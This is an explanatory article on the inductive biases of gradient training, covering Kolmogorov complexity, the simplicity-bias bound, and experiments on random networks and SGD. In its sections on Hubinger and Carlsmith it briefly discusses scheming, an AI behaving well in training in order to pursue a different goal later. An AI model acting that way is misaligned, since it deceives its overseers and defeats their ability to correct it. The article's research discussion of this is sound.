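# Which functions does gradient training prefer? The evidence on the inductive biases of SGD and what alignment arguments can draw from it

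## What is an inductive bias, and what could "simple" mean?

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Once these are fixed, the network computes one particular function, such as one that takes a picture and returns a label. Training searches for parameter values that make the outputs match a set of examples. Usually an enormous number of different functions match the examples equally well, and the inductive bias of a training process is whatever makes it arrive at one of these functions rather than another. Researchers often describe that bias as a preference for simple functions, but "simple" has at least half a dozen technical meanings, and a function that is simple in one sense may not be simple in another.

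### What training leaves open

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the examples (zero means a perfect match). The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise it fastest. A gradient step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

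Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which scales each step. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples instead of from all of them. Adam, a popular variant, also adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Researchers often use "SGD" to mean SGD and all its variants, which is harmless as long as they behave alike.

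This rule refers only to the loss on the training examples, so it doesn't directly constrain what the network does with any other input. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, illustrates this with an example he credits to Ajeya Cotra. A classifier is trained on blue things of one shape and red things of another, then shown the same shapes with the colours swapped. "Go by colour" and "go by shape" both fit the training data perfectly, but they disagree about every swapped picture. Hubinger says that the network always goes by colour. He cites no experiment for that, and he adds that the field doesn't understand inductive biases very well, but whichever rule the network learns, the training loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

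A version with two parameters shows what determines whether the model uses colour or shape. Let x₁ be +1 for blue and −1 for red, let x₂ be +1 for one shape and −1 for the other, and let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with targets +1 and −1 and squared error as the loss. In the training data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the loss is zero for any of the infinitely many pairs of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1. Each gradient step on these data changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. If training starts at (0.2, 0), it ends at (0.6, 0.4), and the model classifies a swapped picture by colour. If it starts at (0, 0.2), it ends at (0.4, 0.6), and the model classifies the picture by shape. The input encoding also matters. If colour is encoded as ±2 instead of ±1 and training starts at (0, 0), it ends at (0.4, 0.2), and the model again classifies by colour.

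Real networks can behave like this. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and varied the scale of the random starting weights. Under plain SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every setting reached more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. The Adam optimiser reduced the spread to 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned SGD recipe eliminated it. So "the inductive bias of SGD" is shorthand for the bias of a whole training recipe, including the architecture (the layout of layers and connections), starting weights, optimiser and learning rate. Path dependence is the degree to which the final function depends on the route training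 took, and not only on the data and the architecture.

### The random-label experiment

Classical statistics gave reason to hope that a network's architecture rules out functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Its central theorem, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains, concerns the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If a learner can only return functions from a low-capacity class, its score on the training data is probably a good guide to its score on new data.

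Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary networks can fit random labels. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained without retuning. An Inception-type network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. It scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes gives. The same network scored 85.75% on the test images when trained on the true labels with no added measures against overfitting. On ImageNet, with over a million images and random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger network got 95.20% of the training labels right. Networks could also fit images of pure noise, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

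Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples that have d numbers each. For 50,000 small photographs, that is a little over 100,000 parameters, far fewer than the Inception network had.

The networks that fitted random labels also fitted every mixture of true and random labels that Zhang and colleagues tried, so the result isn't limited to purely random labels. If we add several thousand other pictures with wrong labels to the real training set and the fit is again perfect, the resulting network matches all of the real training data and is wrong about the added pictures. The architecture allows such a network, and gradient descent can reach it. With the real training set alone, gradient descent finds a better network, and something other than the architecture's limits must explain why.

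Researchers then turned from the capacity of the class to the particular function that training picks out, and proposed that this function is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" now describes a single function instead of a class. Theorems tie the capacity of a class to performance on new data, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, unless one adds an assumption about the data. The simplicity of a class and that of its members can also differ greatly. The family of curves sin(αx) looks simple because it has only one parameter, yet some choice of α will match any labelling of suitably placed points, however many there are. The objection is to using simplicity to explain good performance. Training might still favour functions that are simple in some sense, but why this helps would remain unexplained.

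### Parameters, function, algorithm

"Simple" can describe a trained network's parameters, the function it computes, or the algorithm it runs internally, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

A network's function is only its input-output behaviour. The parameter-function map is the rule that assigns to each setting of the parameters the function it computes, and many settings share a function. For example, in a network built from the common "ReLU" units, which pass positive signals on unchanged and block negative ones, you can multiply the weights going into a unit by ten and divide the weights coming out by ten without changing the function. This usually changes the overall size of the parameters. Programmers draw the parameters at random before training starts, and the map assigns a function to each draw. The prior over functions is the probability of getting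 each function from such a draw.

An algorithm is a way of computing a function, and many algorithms can compute the same function. For example, a program can multiply one-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table of a hundred entries or by repeated addition. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which method the program used, and any measure of the function's simplicity gives both methods the same score.

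### The shortest program and its constant

The best-known measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program, or equivalently a programming language. The complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity near a million bits, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself is likely to print it. The definition also covers functions. A function of n yes-or-no inputs has a truth table with 2ⁿ entries, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the table. No algorithm computes K in general, because some candidate programs run forever and there is no general way to know which. Experimenters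 therefore use a complexity proxy, such as the length of the truth table after ordinary file compression. A table that compresses well has a short description, but one that compresses poorly may have one too.

The Solomonoff prior turns program length into probability. It gives each program p the weight 2 to the power of minus its length, and the probability that a string begins with x is the sum over all programs whose output begins that way:

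$$P(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program that runs for a billion years has the same weight as one of equal length that finishes at once. This already makes the prior an odd model for a network with a fixed number of layers. A preference for algorithms that need little computation to run is a separate bias, called a speed bias. Levin complexity, a variant mentioned in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004), adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

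All of this depends on the choice of U, and the standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

To prove this, we write an interpreter for V as a program on U and put it in front of the shortest V-program for x. The result is a U-program for x that is longer than the V-program by c, the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x.

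The constant c matters little for very long objects, because it is a vanishing share of the total, but it can reverse the order of two particular objects. Suppose that V gives object A a complexity of 1,000 bits and object B 1,050, and that the interpreters in both directions take 300 bits. The theorem then guarantees only that U puts A between 700 and 1,300 bits and B between 750 and 1,350. U might well give A 1,200 bits and B 900. The theorem guarantees that U and V agree on the order only when the gap under V exceeds 600 bits, twice the constant.

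Several hundred bits is in line with Kolmogorov's 1965 guess, quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, that "reasonable" machines should agree to within hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands. A few hundred bits are negligible for his example, the text of *War and Peace*, but they exceed the entire 128-bit truth table of a function of seven yes-or-no inputs. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives the sizes of some interpreters. In a very favourable case, an interpreter for one extremely spare language written in another takes 124 bits. The eight-instruction language Brainfuck needs 1,269 bits to interpret itself, and Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine takes 5,495.

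Those machines were designed by people with no stake in which strings came out as simple. Without that restriction, the complexities of a given sequence on two machines can differ by "literally anything", as Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction*. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to add a special case to an ordinary machine so that one very short program outputs whatever long string one likes. It also considers a machine built so that a row of zeros counts as more complex than any other string of its length. The natural response, which everybody adopts in practice, is to exclude such machines. But then conclusions about which strings are simpler depend partly on a judgement about which machines are reasonable, and a gap of 50 bits may depend entirely on that judgement.

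### Carlsmith's three notions, and the other measures

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) contains the most careful treatment of the word "simple" in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Joe Carlsmith asks whether an AI might behave well in training in order to pursue a different goal later, and he needs to know what "simple" means in arguments from simplicity.

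Carlsmith uses "re-writing simplicity" for a notion he finds in Hubinger: write out the algorithm that the network's weights implement in a language such as Python, and measure the length of the code. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the language in the same way, but Kolmogorov complexity measures the shortest program for the function, whether or not the network runs anything like it. Carlsmith doubts that the constant can be ignored, and says it isn't clear to him when it matters. The differences in simplicity between goals may be small. In a rough calculation for a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose a goal from, he finds that specifying one goal rather than another should take at most about 50 extra bits.

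Parameter simplicity is a measure of how few parameters the network uses to encode an algorithm, and it requires no imaginary programming language. Carlsmith doesn't specify exactly how to measure it, but prefers this notion because parameters are a resource that training really has to allocate. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more free to improve the network's score, so training could favour compact algorithms even if simplicity is not itself a criterion. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the case where simplicity is an extra criterion that decides between networks with equal scores. Only the extra criterion is an inductive bias in the usual sense.

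What he calls "trivial" simplicity is just high prior probability. "The murderer is a man" is more probable at the outset than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", so in this sense it is simpler. Under this definition, the claim that training favours simple functions is true whatever training does, because "simple" means "favoured by training". The claim therefore implies nothing about code length or any other property we could check separately.

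Machine-learning researchers mostly work with measures that are easier to compute.

| Measure | What it describes | Counts as simple when |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | parameters | the weights are small, for instance in the sum of their squares |
| Rank | weight matrices or internal signals | they use few independent directions |
| Flatness | parameters together with the loss | small changes to the weights barely raise the loss |
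| Frequency | function | the output varies slowly as the input varies |
| Sensitivity | function | changing one input rarely changes the output |
| Compressed length | function | a file compressor shrinks the list of outputs a lot |

Some of these measures correspond under special conditions. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that the smallest weight norm with which a network can compute a function grows at the same rate as the function's Kolmogorov complexity divided by the logarithm of that complexity. The theorem covers networks that apply the same layers in a loop and store weights at fixed precision, and it holds in the limit of very complex functions. It concerns the smallest possible norm, which training may never find.

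In general, though, two measures can rank the same two functions in opposite orders. Parity, for example, can take 20 inputs that are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A line of code computes it, but flipping any input always flips the output, so its sensitivity is 20. A second function ignores ten of the 20 inputs and looks up its output for the other ten in a table of 1,024 coin flips. Almost every such table needs a program of about 1,024 bits, which is too much longer than parity's for a constant of 300 to reverse the order. But flipping one of the ten inputs it uses changes the output only about half the time, so its sensitivity is about 5 on average. Parity is therefore far simpler than the coin-flip table by program length but more complex by sensitivity.

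## Do untrained networks already favour simple functions?

The inductive bias of a training recipe could come from the optimiser, the network, or both. To study the network alone, researchers skip training. They draw the parameters at random many times and record which function the network computes each time. The frequencies estimate the network's prior over functions. For small ReLU networks, this prior gives functions with compressible truth tables far more probability than others. With other kinds of unit, the preference can be much weaker.

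### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, used a network small enough for the same function to turn up repeatedly. It takes seven inputs that are each 0 or 1, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and outputs 0 or 1. A function's truth table has one entry for each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can express almost all of them.

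Valle Pérez and colleagues drew every network parameter from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) or uniform distribution, ran the network on all 128 inputs and recorded the table of outputs. They did this ten billion times in the largest sample and ten million times in the others, and counted how often each table came up.

If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. The chance of even one repeat would be less than 1 in 10¹⁸. Instead, some functions came up again and again, and the frequencies covered as wide a range as the sample size allowed. Ranked from the most common down, they closely followed a formula with nothing to adjust:

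$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \, \ln(2^{128})}$$

Here r is a function's rank. The logarithm is about 89, so the formula gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws, the second most common half as many, the third a third as many, and so on. If the formula holds down to the last of the 2¹²⁸ functions, probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because frequencies measured from ten billion draws can differ by a factor of at most ten billion. Changing the distribution of the parameters had very little effect on the curve.

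Valle Pérez and colleagues then compared the functions' probability with their complexity, which they approximated with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. This compression splits a string into "words" and produces fewer when patterns repeat. They averaged the word counts from reading the table forwards and backwards, and multiplied the average by log₂ 128, which is 7. A table of all zeros or all ones gets the minimum value of 7. In a sample of 100 million draws, every high-probability function had low complexity on this measure. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and with two measures related to sensitivity.

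The compressed length of a table also depends on the order in which we list the inputs, though. The usual order is a natural choice, but it isn't part of the function. In that order, a function that returns its last input bit has the table 010101…, which compresses very well. If we shuffle the 128 inputs, the same function gives a table that looks random and compresses poorly.

Counting repeats doesn't work for larger networks, because no function comes up twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore looked only at how a four-layer image network labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They sampled its parameters 250 times and estimated the probability of each resulting set of labels with a formula for infinitely wide networks. The more probable labellings had a lower "critical sample ratio", an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. This extends the pattern to a more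 realistic network, but the probabilities are approximate and "simple" has a different meaning.

### Where the bound comes from

Valle Pérez and colleagues summarise the relation between probability and complexity in what has become known as the simplicity-bias bound:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

P(f) is the prior probability of the function f, and K̃(f) is the complexity proxy. The constants a > 0 and b depend on the network and the proxy but not on f, and ≲ marks an approximate upper limit. The limit halves each time K̃ rises by 1/a.

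The bound comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), who proposed it for many kinds of map in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. They also show how to estimate the constants in advance. The constant a is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the highest output complexity, and b is about zero by default. For the seven-input network the logarithm is 128, so the bound for the most complex functions is about 2⁻¹²⁸, the average probability of a function.

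Behind this is the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974. If we draw programs at random with the same weights as in the Solomonoff prior, the shortest program for x already gives x a probability of at least 2 to the power of minus K(x). Levin proved that all the longer programs for x add at most a constant factor:

$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+c}$$

A neural network can't run forever, and every setting of its parameters gives some function, so it isn't a universal machine. Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker result for maps like the one from a network's parameters to its functions. Applied to a network, with M for that map, the derivation goes as follows.

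Stored at finite precision, the parameters have a finite number of possible settings. A short program that has access to M can therefore go through all the settings, see which function each one gives, and make a list of the functions with their probabilities. This would take absurdly long, but running time doesn't count towards Kolmogorov complexity. A standard coding method then assigns each function on the list a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) + 1 bits, so that common functions get short codewords. A function with a probability of one in a thousand gets about 11 bits. The codeword and the short program together describe f, and the shortest description of f can't be longer than this one. If K(f|M) is the length of the shortest program for f that has access to M, then

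$$K(f|M) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)} + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(f) \le 2^{-K(f|M)+c}$$

If M has a short description, access to it saves few bits in describing f, so K(f|M) is close to K(f). This gives an upper limit in terms of true Kolmogorov complexity. The last step replaces K with a proxy and uses a and b to account for the unknown constant and for differences between the proxy and K. Dingle and colleagues call the result an ansatz, meaning an assumed form to be tested. They tested it on RNA folding and on models of the daily biological clock, financial trading and plant growth. In all four, more complex outputs had lower probabilities, roughly as the bound predicts.

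### The conditions, and what the bound allows

Dingle and colleagues expect the bound to hold for maps that meet five conditions:

1. The map is simple, meaning that it takes far fewer bits to describe than a typical output does.
2. It has many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can receive more inputs than others.
3. It has a large number of possible outputs.
4. It is nonlinear, because a linear map can't favour any output.
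5. It is "well behaved". It doesn't mainly produce outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can print but a file compressor can't shrink.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet all five conditions, although they consider the fifth the least understood. For the first, they point out that the map has a short description: read the parameters, put them into the architecture, and evaluate the network on every possible input. This description grows only with the logarithm of the number of input variables, while each added variable doubles the length of the truth table.

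That argument applies to networks with many inputs. With seven inputs the table has only 128 bits, and a program that evaluates a network with two hidden layers is probably longer than that in any ordinary programming language. The derivation therefore doesn't really cover the seven-input experiment, and the good fit there is an empirical finding. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for their own small systems. They are surprised that the bound works so well there, and conjecture that it applies well outside the range where they can prove it.

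The first condition matters in practice. Dingle and colleagues built a map that violates it and looks rather like one layer of a network. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s, then turns each negative result into 0 and every other result into 1. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but an output's probability didn't correlate with its complexity. Any description of this map has to include the 1,024 random entries, which determine which outputs are common. When Dingle and colleagues instead made each row a shifted copy of the row above, a bias towards simple outputs appeared, but only if the first row was very simple. A parameter-function map can avoid this problem because the random weights are its input rather than a fixed part of the map.

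Even where the bound holds, it is only an upper limit, so a function with high probability must be simple, but a simple function may still have very low probability. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) even treats an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a sign of simplicity bias. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020), Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis found that the further an output falls below the limit, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Since few inputs are simple, such outputs can't have much probability in total. Drawing parameters at random therefore usually gives a function fairly near the limit, while a function picked at random from all functions may well be far below it.

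The bound would also hold if there were no bias. If each of the 2¹²⁸ functions had the same probability, all of them would satisfy it, because the limit never falls much below 2⁻¹²⁸. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't prove a map is biased, only that any bias will follow the bound. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) restates the bound in the same form for use in biology and lists deep neural networks among the systems that show simplicity bias.

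### A proof for the smallest network

For one very simple network, there is a proof that the bias exists. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, studied the perceptron, a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. They asked how many of the 2ⁿ possible inputs a random perceptron with n inputs maps to 1. With t for this number, and for any distribution of weights in which positive and negative signs are equally likely, they proved that

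$$P(t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } 0 \le t < 2^n$$

The number of inputs for which a random perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to take any of its possible values. A perceptron with two input bits shows how the proof works. Suppose the sizes of the weights are drawn first, say 2 and 1, and the signs afterwards. With weights (2, 1) the perceptron outputs 1 for three of the four inputs, with (2, −1) for two, with (−2, 1) for one, and with (−2, −1) for none. The four choices of signs are equally likely, so the four counts are too. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues showed that the same is true for any sizes and any number of input bits.

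With seven inputs, each count of 1s from 0 to 127 has a probability of 1/128. Only one function has no 1s in its table, so its probability is 1/128, compared with 2⁻¹²⁸ if we filled in the table with coin flips. Seven of the functions a perceptron can express have exactly one 1, and they share another 1/128, so each has a probability of 1/896 on average. Many more functions have about 64 ones, and they also share only 1/128 for each count. Individual functions with very few 1s, or very few 0s, therefore have a higher probability on average.

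Mingard, Skalse and colleagues describe this as a bias towards low entropy. If p is the fraction of 1s in the table, the entropy is

$$H(f) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 for a constant function and reaches its maximum of 1 when half the entries in the function's truth table are 1s. A function with low entropy is always simple in one sense, because we can write it as a short list of exceptions. For a function of seven inputs with three 1s in its table, a logical formula with fewer than 42 connectives such as AND and OR is enough. But a simple function can also have high entropy. With seven inputs, the function that returns its last input and the parity function both have exactly 64 ones, so both have maximum entropy.

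Among functions with the same number of 1s, random perceptrons still produced some far more often than others, in some cases clearly favouring the more compressible ones. This additional bias, which looks more like a preference for patterns, was weaker when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution than from a Gaussian. The theorem about entropy holds for both distributions, but it proves only a preference for lopsided tables.

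A perceptron is too limited to compute even the parity of two inputs. For deeper networks, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that each added layer of ReLU units strengthens the bias towards low entropy, in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

### Weakening the bias

A bias towards simple functions could help explain why trained networks do well on new data, since real data tend to have simple patterns. But in ReLU networks, changing the scale of the random weights barely changes the prior, which makes it hard to test whether this bias or some other property of the network is responsible for the good performance.

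Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, solved this by switching to tanh units, which smoothly squash any signal into the range from −1 to 1. The experiment used the same seven yes-or-no inputs and a network with ten layers of 40 units. When the random weights had a standard deviation of 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, but raising it to 8 weakened the bias towards simple functions.

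They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, using a variant of SGD that trains more on difficult examples, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for target functions of different complexity. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias made significantly more errors. On very complex targets, both networks did badly. A learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target. The strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased one usually learned a more complex function.

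Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that even with the weaker bias, at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This isn't enough to make a random draw likely to be simple, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2 to the power of K. If each has a probability proportional to 2 to the power of −K, the two factors cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. The strongly biased network came close to this. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2 to the power of −0.9K, a level 100 bits more complex has 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much total probability. So even the strongly biased prior favours individual simple functions without making a simple outcome more likely than a complex one.

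The cancellation resembles the weighting in the Solomonoff prior. In the 2023 preprint of this work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues leave open whether the link to Solomonoff's theory is superficial or profound.

Another experiment, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, connects the prior to the older idea of capacity. They capped complexity and discarded every trained network whose function exceeded the cap. The learner that picks functions at random did steadily worse as the cap rose above the target's complexity, as classical theory predicts. The strongly biased network's performance hardly changed, because it rarely learned complex functions even when the cap allowed them.

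Larger random weights change the starting point of training as well as the prior, which weakens the comparison between the two tanh networks. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, a better training recipe removed the harm done by larger starting weights. To support their explanation, Mingard, Rees and colleagues multiplied the prior by a term that depends only on the data. The result predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. Whether training follows the prior in general is a separate question.

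The pattern also appeared on image data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The error on new images rose with the scale of the random weights and with depth. When they made the MNIST target more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the labels, the advantage of the strongly biased network shrank. They couldn't make the bias much stronger than it normally is, so these experiments show only what happens when it gets weaker.

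### Other units and other architectures

The tanh results show that a preference for simple functions isn't a general property of neural networks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined which parts of a network produce this preference. They gave networks two numerical inputs instead of seven yes-or-no ones, drew the weights at random, and evaluated each network on a regular grid of points. The outputs form a greyscale picture, which is smooth for a simple function and looks like static for a complex one. They measured complexity in three ways: compressed length, the average frequency of the waves that make up the picture, and a similar average for polynomials. The three measures were closely correlated.

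With ReLU units, almost every random network gave a simple picture, whatever its depth or weight size. The preference for simplicity was stronger than in the seven-input experiments, where random draws spread across all levels of complexity. The inputs probably explain much of the difference. Neighbouring points on a grid are nearly identical, so a smooth function gives them similar outputs, whereas changing a yes-or-no input from 0 to 1 is always a large step.

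With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose dramatically as the networks got deeper or their weights larger. Smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as the GELU, showed only a slight increase. Teney and colleagues then added other common components:

| Change to the network | What it means | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | each layer's input is part of its output | falls to among the lowest levels for all units tested |
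| Layer normalisation | a rescaling of the signals within each layer | no longer depends on the size of the weights |
| More units per layer | greater width | stays the same |
| Multiplicative interactions | signals inside the network multiply each other | rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU units |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It has a single layer of sine units, one per frequency, so that random weights give all frequencies equal importance. Its random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but it is practically useless, which they attribute to its lack of bias.

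An untrained architecture's bias toward a certain level of complexity partly carries over into training. Teney and colleagues found a strong correlation between the complexity of an architecture's functions with random weights and their complexity after ordinary gradient training. A bias toward complex functions can even be an advantage when the target is complex, as in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. So the bias helps when it matches the complexity of the task, which is low for many tasks.

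It is hard to predict from the table alone what a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, will prefer. It has residual connections and layer normalisation, but its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, multiply internal signals with each other. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity, and that changes to the architecture can alter how complex the sequences are. They report that Goldblum and colleagues had earlier shown that language models with random weights prefer low-complexity sequences, a preference that researchers had attributed to training. On such measures of complexity, a sequence that repeats a single symbol forever is about as simple as possible, so an untrained model can score as strongly biased towards simplicity without any tendency to find the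 short rule behind a more varied sequence.

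## Is the preference due to SGD or to the network?

In small networks trained on plenty of examples with clean labels, the preference for simple functions comes almost entirely from the network, and SGD is little more than a fast way of finding parameters that fit the data. When examples are few or labels are noisy, the training recipe also has a large effect on which function is learned.

### Training as random sampling

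Suppose we trained a network without gradients, by drawing parameters at random until the network got every training example right. If we did this many times, each function that fits the training set S would turn up in proportion to its prior probability:

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit S. Functions that don't fit have a posterior probability of zero. The B stands for Bayes, because this is Bayes' rule for data without noise. If only three functions fit, with prior probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸, the first turns up 98% of the time.

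Let P_SGD(f|S) be the probability that SGD, started from random parameters, ends at f. The hypothesis is that the two probabilities are about equal. If so, SGD's bias would come mostly from the prior over functions.

SGD need not find functions with the same probabilities as random sampling. Random sampling finds a function in proportion to the volume of parameter space that computes it. SGD finds it in proportion to the volume of starting points from which training leads there, which can be large even when the function itself occupies a tiny region. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give a condition under which SGD would eventually sample parameters according to their Bayesian posterior probabilities. The noise from choosing batches at random would have to be the right size and equally strong in all directions and at all points.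 In practice, the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and SGD may need far more training than anyone does to reach those probabilities.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) make a looser argument. The volumes of different functions can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A function with a vastly larger volume than the others probably also has more starting points that lead to it, even if volume and the number of starting points don't match exactly. The argument only works when the differences in volume are big enough to outweigh everything else that affects training.

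### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on MNIST, with the digits grouped into even and odd. They used 10,000 training images and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They defined a "function" as the list of labels a network gives to 100 test images. About 10³⁰ such lists are compatible with a perfect score on the training set.

To estimate P_SGD, they trained the network a million times from fresh random parameters, stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each list of labels came up. Guessing parameters until some fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so they approximated P_B with a Gaussian process, a bell-shaped distribution over functions. The outputs of a random network approach this distribution as its layers get wider, and it can be conditioned on the training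 labels by direct calculation. They drew a million samples from the conditioned distribution.

The average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The functions that came up in the samples had probabilities many orders of magnitude higher, and for these the SGD and random-sampling estimates typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Functions found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. SGD did slightly worse, if anything, getting 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, compared with 1.61% for random sampling.

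Mingard and colleagues found a similar correlation for image networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), for a text network trained on film reviews, and for Adam and three other variants of SGD. Mingard, Rees and colleagues later reported a close match for the seven-input network too.

Both methods got about 98 of the 100 MNIST images right, so they had to agree on most labels. Mingard and colleagues also found that each image had its own probability of error, roughly independent of the others, and that multiplying these probabilities gave a good estimate of how often several errors occur together. Much of the agreement therefore consists of both methods making mistakes on the same few images. The agreement is still informative, since most of the 10³⁰ functions get about half the images wrong. But two networks that give the same 100 labels count as one function here, however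 much they differ on other inputs.

The match between SGD and random sampling got much worse when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. SGD's error rose to 13.4%, against 5.8% for random sampling. Functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. This fits the argument about volumes, because the corrupted labels made the differences in probability between functions much smaller.

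The training recipe also mattered on clean data. With Adam and a cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers), the error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. With squared error as the loss, larger batches lowered the error instead. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order relative to the question of why a network does better than chance at all. That is fair for their purpose, but an error rate that more than doubles matters to someone who wants to know which function training will produce.

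### Guess and check

The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide layers, so sampling real networks would be better. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, using a method they call "guess and check". They drew all the parameters at random, kept the network if it classified every training example correctly, and otherwise drew again. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's. From this they proposed the "volume hypothesis", that among parameters that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up much more volume than those that don't.

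Chiang, Ni and colleagues described the experiment in a talk on this work, *Loss landscape is all you need*. They used a LeNet, a small image classifier, with over 10,000 parameters. It had to tell two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images apart after seeing between 2 and 32 training examples. The training sets were tiny because the number of guesses needed grows very quickly with each added example. Coin flips would get 32 labels right about once in four billion tries. The network was flexible enough to get all the training examples right and all 10,000 test examples wrong, yet guess and check did much better than a linear model.

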